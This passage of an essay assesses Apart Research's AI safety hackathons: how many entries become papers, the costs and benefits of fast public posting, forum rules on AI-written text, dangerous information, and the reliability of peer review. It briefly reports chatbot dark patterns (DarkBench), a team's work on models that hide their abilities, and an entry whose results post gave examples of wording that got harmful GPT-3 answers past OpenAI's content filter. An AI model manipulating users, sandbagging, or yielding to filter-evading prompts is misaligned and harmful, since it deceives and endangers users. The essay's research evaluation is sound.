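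On average, the researchers found dark patterns in 48% of conversations. They had written the prompts to provoke this behaviour, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday use. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Another team has since extended the test to nearly 40 models in *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026).

### How many entries become papers?

In November 2025, Apart reported 22 peer-reviewed papers and 485 entries, a ratio of 4.5%. In October 2026, its website listed more than 60 publications and more than 1,700 entries, or about 3.5%. Neither percentage is a success rate, so the drop doesn't show that entries became less likely to lead to papers.

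Apart credits the 22 papers to its 105 fellows and doesn't say how many began as entries. Entries also don't match papers one to one, since Foote's entry led to several papers and DarkBench drew on several events. The later count covers "publications", which may include preprints and reports that never went through peer review.

The count of 485 entries was probably already out of date in November 2025, in which case the true ratio at that point was lower than 4.5%. The count of 1,700 includes many entries from 2026 that have had little time to become papers. Tice's team, for example, took well over a year to get from the weekend to the main NeurIPS conference.

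Individual events give a cleaner count. At least two of the 25 entries from November 2022 led to papers, as did at least one of the 21 from the deception event. Apart Research reports two NeurIPS workshop papers from an event on multi-agent systems, which also had 21 entries. That is five papers from 67 entries, or about 7%. The average event probably does worse, because these three are known for their successes, though some papers may be missing from the count.

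Studies of ordinary hackathons suggest that most projects stop when the event ends. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, warns that most participants may not want to continue or may quickly lose interest. In a study of five teams in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019), about 70% of members said they intended to carry on, but none did. Other groups planned to take over two of the projects because they were already working on something similar.

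The percentages aren't comparable with Apart's, because a project counts as continued once somebody picks it up again, while a paper requires months of work and reviewers' approval. Comparing who did the work is more useful. In all of Apart's cases above, at least one member of the original team stayed on and other researchers joined.

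## Is fast public posting worth its costs?

Most entries never become papers, so a forum post or a page on Apart's site is usually a team's only publication. Posting straight away should let other researchers build on an idea within weeks. It should also give newcomers a public record of their work and make available small or negative results that would otherwise go unpublished. The evidence for these benefits is patchy.

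### Who uses the results early?

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like "three years in the rest of the world". In the NeurIPS (2026) schedule, reviewing runs from 29 May to 22 July before authors see any reviews. By comparison, the results post for the Alignment Jam on interpretability took four days.

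Some forum users would happily do without formal review. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, who had come to the forum from neuroscience, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" when readers could respond in the comments. That works for posts that get comments, but Apart's results posts got almost none.

Outsiders who read a results post and built on it within weeks are hard to find. The best example of quick use is the multi-agent event, which the Cooperative AI Foundation ran with Apart to gather material for a report with tight deadlines. Apart Research counts two contributions from the event to that report, but the foundation was a partner and didn't need a forum post to find the entries. Nanda also moved quickly on Foote's project, but he already knew about it before the post appeared because he was judging it.

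### Small results and missing failures

At the first event, Lucas Jun Koba Sato gave a language model 30 nonsense syllogisms, such as "All trees are fish. All fish are horses. Therefore, all trees are horses", and asked it to judge the reasoning. The model did poorly with every prompting method he tried. A conference would be unlikely to accept a result this small on its own, but it could save someone else from spending a weekend on the same experiment.

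The results posts were still mostly lists of successes. The first described five of seven projects, and the interpretability post described 10 of 25. Readers who want to know what didn't work have to look through the other entries.

This matters because some projects will succeed by luck. Suppose 25 teams each test an idea that is in fact wrong, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team finds something is:

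1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72%

With 234 teams, you'd expect about 12 false positives, enough to fill a list of winners. This is only an illustration, since real entries aren't all wrong and many don't use a statistical test. Apart's defence is that its posts gave the total number of entries and linked to the rest, which is more than most conferences do for the papers they reject. A line on what each losing team had tried would have helped more.

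### What newcomers get out of it

After the interpretability event, participants' average stated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. Only 28 of the roughly 70 people who had submitted something answered, and those who enjoyed the weekend were probably more likely to reply. There was no comparison group. The 52.5% average before the event also suggests that many of them were already inclined to work on interpretability.

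Apart later reported that participants shifted by an average of 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety, and that 80% found the weekend at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Both figures are based on participants' own assessments. The surveys also covered the event as a whole, so a team whose report never went online could have given the same answers.

The career stories are more concrete, but Apart Research selected them for a fundraising post. Philip Quirke went from an IT job with no AI experience to leading research at Martian, an AI company. Cameron Tice, whose team worked on models that hide their abilities, founded a research organisation. Sami Jawhar joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, largely because of a hackathon project.

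Apart counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations by November 2025. That is 29% of its 105 fellows but only 0.6% of its 5,000 hackathon participants. Some of the people placed might have found similar jobs anyway.

It's also doubtful that public posting contributed much to the career changes. Apart attributes them to publications at top venues, which give newcomers a credential that employers recognise. METR had co-hosted a hackathon with Apart, so it could get to know participants directly. A forum post may still help someone with no degree or contacts in the field, but none of Apart's cases isolates that effect.

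### What an event costs

Apart Research estimated in November 2025 that $12,500 would pay for a hackathon with over 300 people, or about $42 per person. Earlier that year, it had put the cost of three events at $50,000, or nearly $17,000 each. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 per hackathon. The figures probably differ in how much staff time they include.

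The Bogotá site in June 2026 cost about $3,430, according to its organiser, and nearly half of that went on food. That comes to $104 for each of the 33 people who attended and about $310 for each of their 11 reports. The total leaves out the organisers' unpaid time, as well as the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart covered centrally.

Apart's 2025 estimate for the cost of a peer-reviewed paper was $25,000. The same money would pay for about 80 more reports at Bogotá's cost per report. If Schipper's experience of two sound reports in eight held more widely, about 20 of them would be sound. An expert would need 27 to 40 hours to find those 20, at 20 to 30 minutes per report.

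Nearly all of this goes into holding an event. Once the reports exist, posting them takes Apart little extra money or work, and most of the remaining burden falls on readers.

### Objections to fast posting

Nobody on the forums seems to have criticised Apart for how it posts results. The closest thing is *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a 2025 EA Forum post by a former participant who had donated about $300. The donor asked why Apart needed $954,800 at short notice and had no cash reserve, but did not object to posting weekend work. The objections below are general objections to fast publication, applied to Apart.

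People may cite unchecked claims as findings. A Transformer article argues that AI safety researchers have built their own publishing system and that their ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. It also reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Rediscovery seems especially likely at a hackathon, where teams have little time to read earlier work.

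The usual reply is that machine learning researchers read and cite unreviewed preprints all the time. By the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter, Adam Gleave of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI told Transformer. That's fair, but the interpretability results post could easily mislead a hurried reader, because it opened with one confident line per winner and left Nanda's objections for further down. Apart could have fixed much of this by including the main objection in each opening line.

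Another objection is that many short reports use up experts' attention. Results posts addressed this reasonably well, since a reader could finish one in a few minutes and skip the other entries. But judges had to sort the entries first, and their workload grows with every entry. Apart has named "diminishing returns on novelty" as a risk of the hackathon model, and if later events produce fewer new ideas, each good one will take more judging time to find.

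### AI-written reports

AI makes this problem worse, because a team can now produce a polished report faster than a judge can read it. LessWrong once advised authors who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. At that rate, a 3,000-word report takes its author an hour, which is longer than the half-hour a judge spends on it. Without such a rule, the author could finish it in a few minutes.

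LessWrong has since tightened its rules on AI-written text. Under the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors must put any text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block that names the model. Code, light editing and help with research are exempt. A detector scores each post, and the site automatically rejects those above a threshold, even from established users. The moderators' main reason is that a post should be the author's own testimony, so that readers who ask why the author is confident in a claim can get a real answer.

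Newcomers face stricter rules. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Moderators also assess every new user's first post, and *New User's Guide to LessWrong* warns of "particularly high standards" for new users who write about AI. A typical hackathon participant with an AI-polished report would struggle to get it onto the site. In 2022, such a participant could appear on LessWrong through Kran's post without passing moderation alone. The site keeps even rejected posts publicly visible in a separate section, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains.

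Neel Nanda was among the critics of the labelling rule. He often dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it and then edits the result, and he thought he might have to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that light tidying of dictated text was fine, and one reported that the detector had scored all four of Nanda's examples at zero.

The EA Forum is more permissive than LessWrong. Since July 2026 it has run posts through an AI detector, labelled those that score high enough as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and left readers to decide. The Bogotá organiser's account, which opens with a note that AI heavily edited the text, appeared there. LessWrong would probably have required most of it to go in a labelled block.

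Neither forum's labels show whether a result is true. One LessWrong commenter cared far more about whether the facts in a post came from an AI than about who wrote the sentences. That seems right for research reports, because a team can describe a broken experiment entirely in its own words.

### Dangerous information

Fast posting is much harder to defend when an entry includes instructions for causing harm, because researchers can correct a wrong finding later but can't take back those instructions.

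Apart ran into a mild version of the problem at its first event. One team wrote 123 prompts meant to draw harmful answers from GPT-3, one of OpenAI's main language models at the time, and rated 115 of the answers as dangerous. OpenAI's content filter flagged only 22. The results post reported these figures, gave examples of wording that got past the filter, and linked to the data.

There is a case for publishing this, because anyone with access to the model could have found the same gaps, and public attention gives a company a reason to close them. But the post could have made its point with the figures alone, and it doesn't mention any advance warning to OpenAI.

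Apart became more careful afterwards. It withheld an entry from the AI testing event that December, and its 2023 funding application listed dangerous information first among the ways the organisation could fail. By 2024 it applied a Responsible Disclosure Policy to all its events, according to *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*.

For the April 2026 biosecurity event, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues planned to review every entry for dangerous information before releasing it, and to hold back code or data that would make misuse easier. The organisers also turned down proposed topics that would have had teams directly stress-test biosafety measures. This is probably the most useful safeguard, because it avoids creating dangerous material that could leak. The team described these plans before the event, so their account doesn't show how many entries the reviewers held back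 or whether they missed any that were dangerous.

### How reliable is peer review?

Peer review is slower, but it would be worth the wait if it reliably separated good work from bad. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, tested this on 882 randomly chosen submissions. They made a copy of each paper and gave the two copies to separate committees, which didn't know about the experiment. These counts follow from their totals:

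| Decision | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Each accepted about 22.7% of its papers, so if they had picked at random they would have disagreed on:

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35%

For authors, a more telling number is the share of acceptances that the other committee would have overturned:

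203 ÷ (203 + 2 × 99) = 50.6%

A paper accepted by one committee therefore had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a rejected paper. Reviewers clearly detect some real differences in quality, but they still disagreed about roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16% if those don't count. Some authors also replied properly only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have skewed the results. More worryingly, one committee sometimes caught an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, so a mistake like Foote's could get past peer review too.

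The two NeurIPS committees agreed least about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers, each roughly the best 3%, for talks and other special recognition, and only three papers were on both lists. Apart also picked about 3% of entries in June 2026, with six winners from 216. Unless its judges are far more consistent than those at NeurIPS, a different panel would have chosen mostly different winners.

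Conferences are also running short of reviewers. Submissions to the main NeurIPS programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) needed 18,054 reviewers to write 76,139 reviews, more than four each. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports a worse shortage at the shared reviewing service for language technology conferences. Submissions there rose 62% between January and May 2026, from 10,518 to 17,087, but the number of reviewers grew only 23%. Submitting hundreds of weekend reports would slow reviewing further, and reviewers would reject most of them.

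### Would arXiv be a good compromise?

A 2022 LessWrong post argued that the better forum posts should also go on arXiv, where they would appear in Google Scholar, collect citations and reach researchers who don't read the forums. One commenter had prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies and had almost always left out anything that academic search engines didn't list, so even good forum posts would rarely have reached those readers.

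According to the post, submitting to arXiv sometimes takes less than an hour. When Nanda submitted his own research on how small networks learn arithmetic, arXiv rejected the PDF as a "blog post". He had someone typeset it properly, and arXiv rejected it again without giving a reason.

Other commenters' experience suggests that rewriting is the main burden of turning a post into a paper. One author spent perhaps 20 hours on a forum post and then logged 89 more turning it into a paper, while a co-author put in another 20 to 60. Another commenter proposed that only work that took at least about 300 hours should go on arXiv. Participants in the first Alignment Jam averaged 17 hours each, so even a team of five would have put in only about 85 hours.
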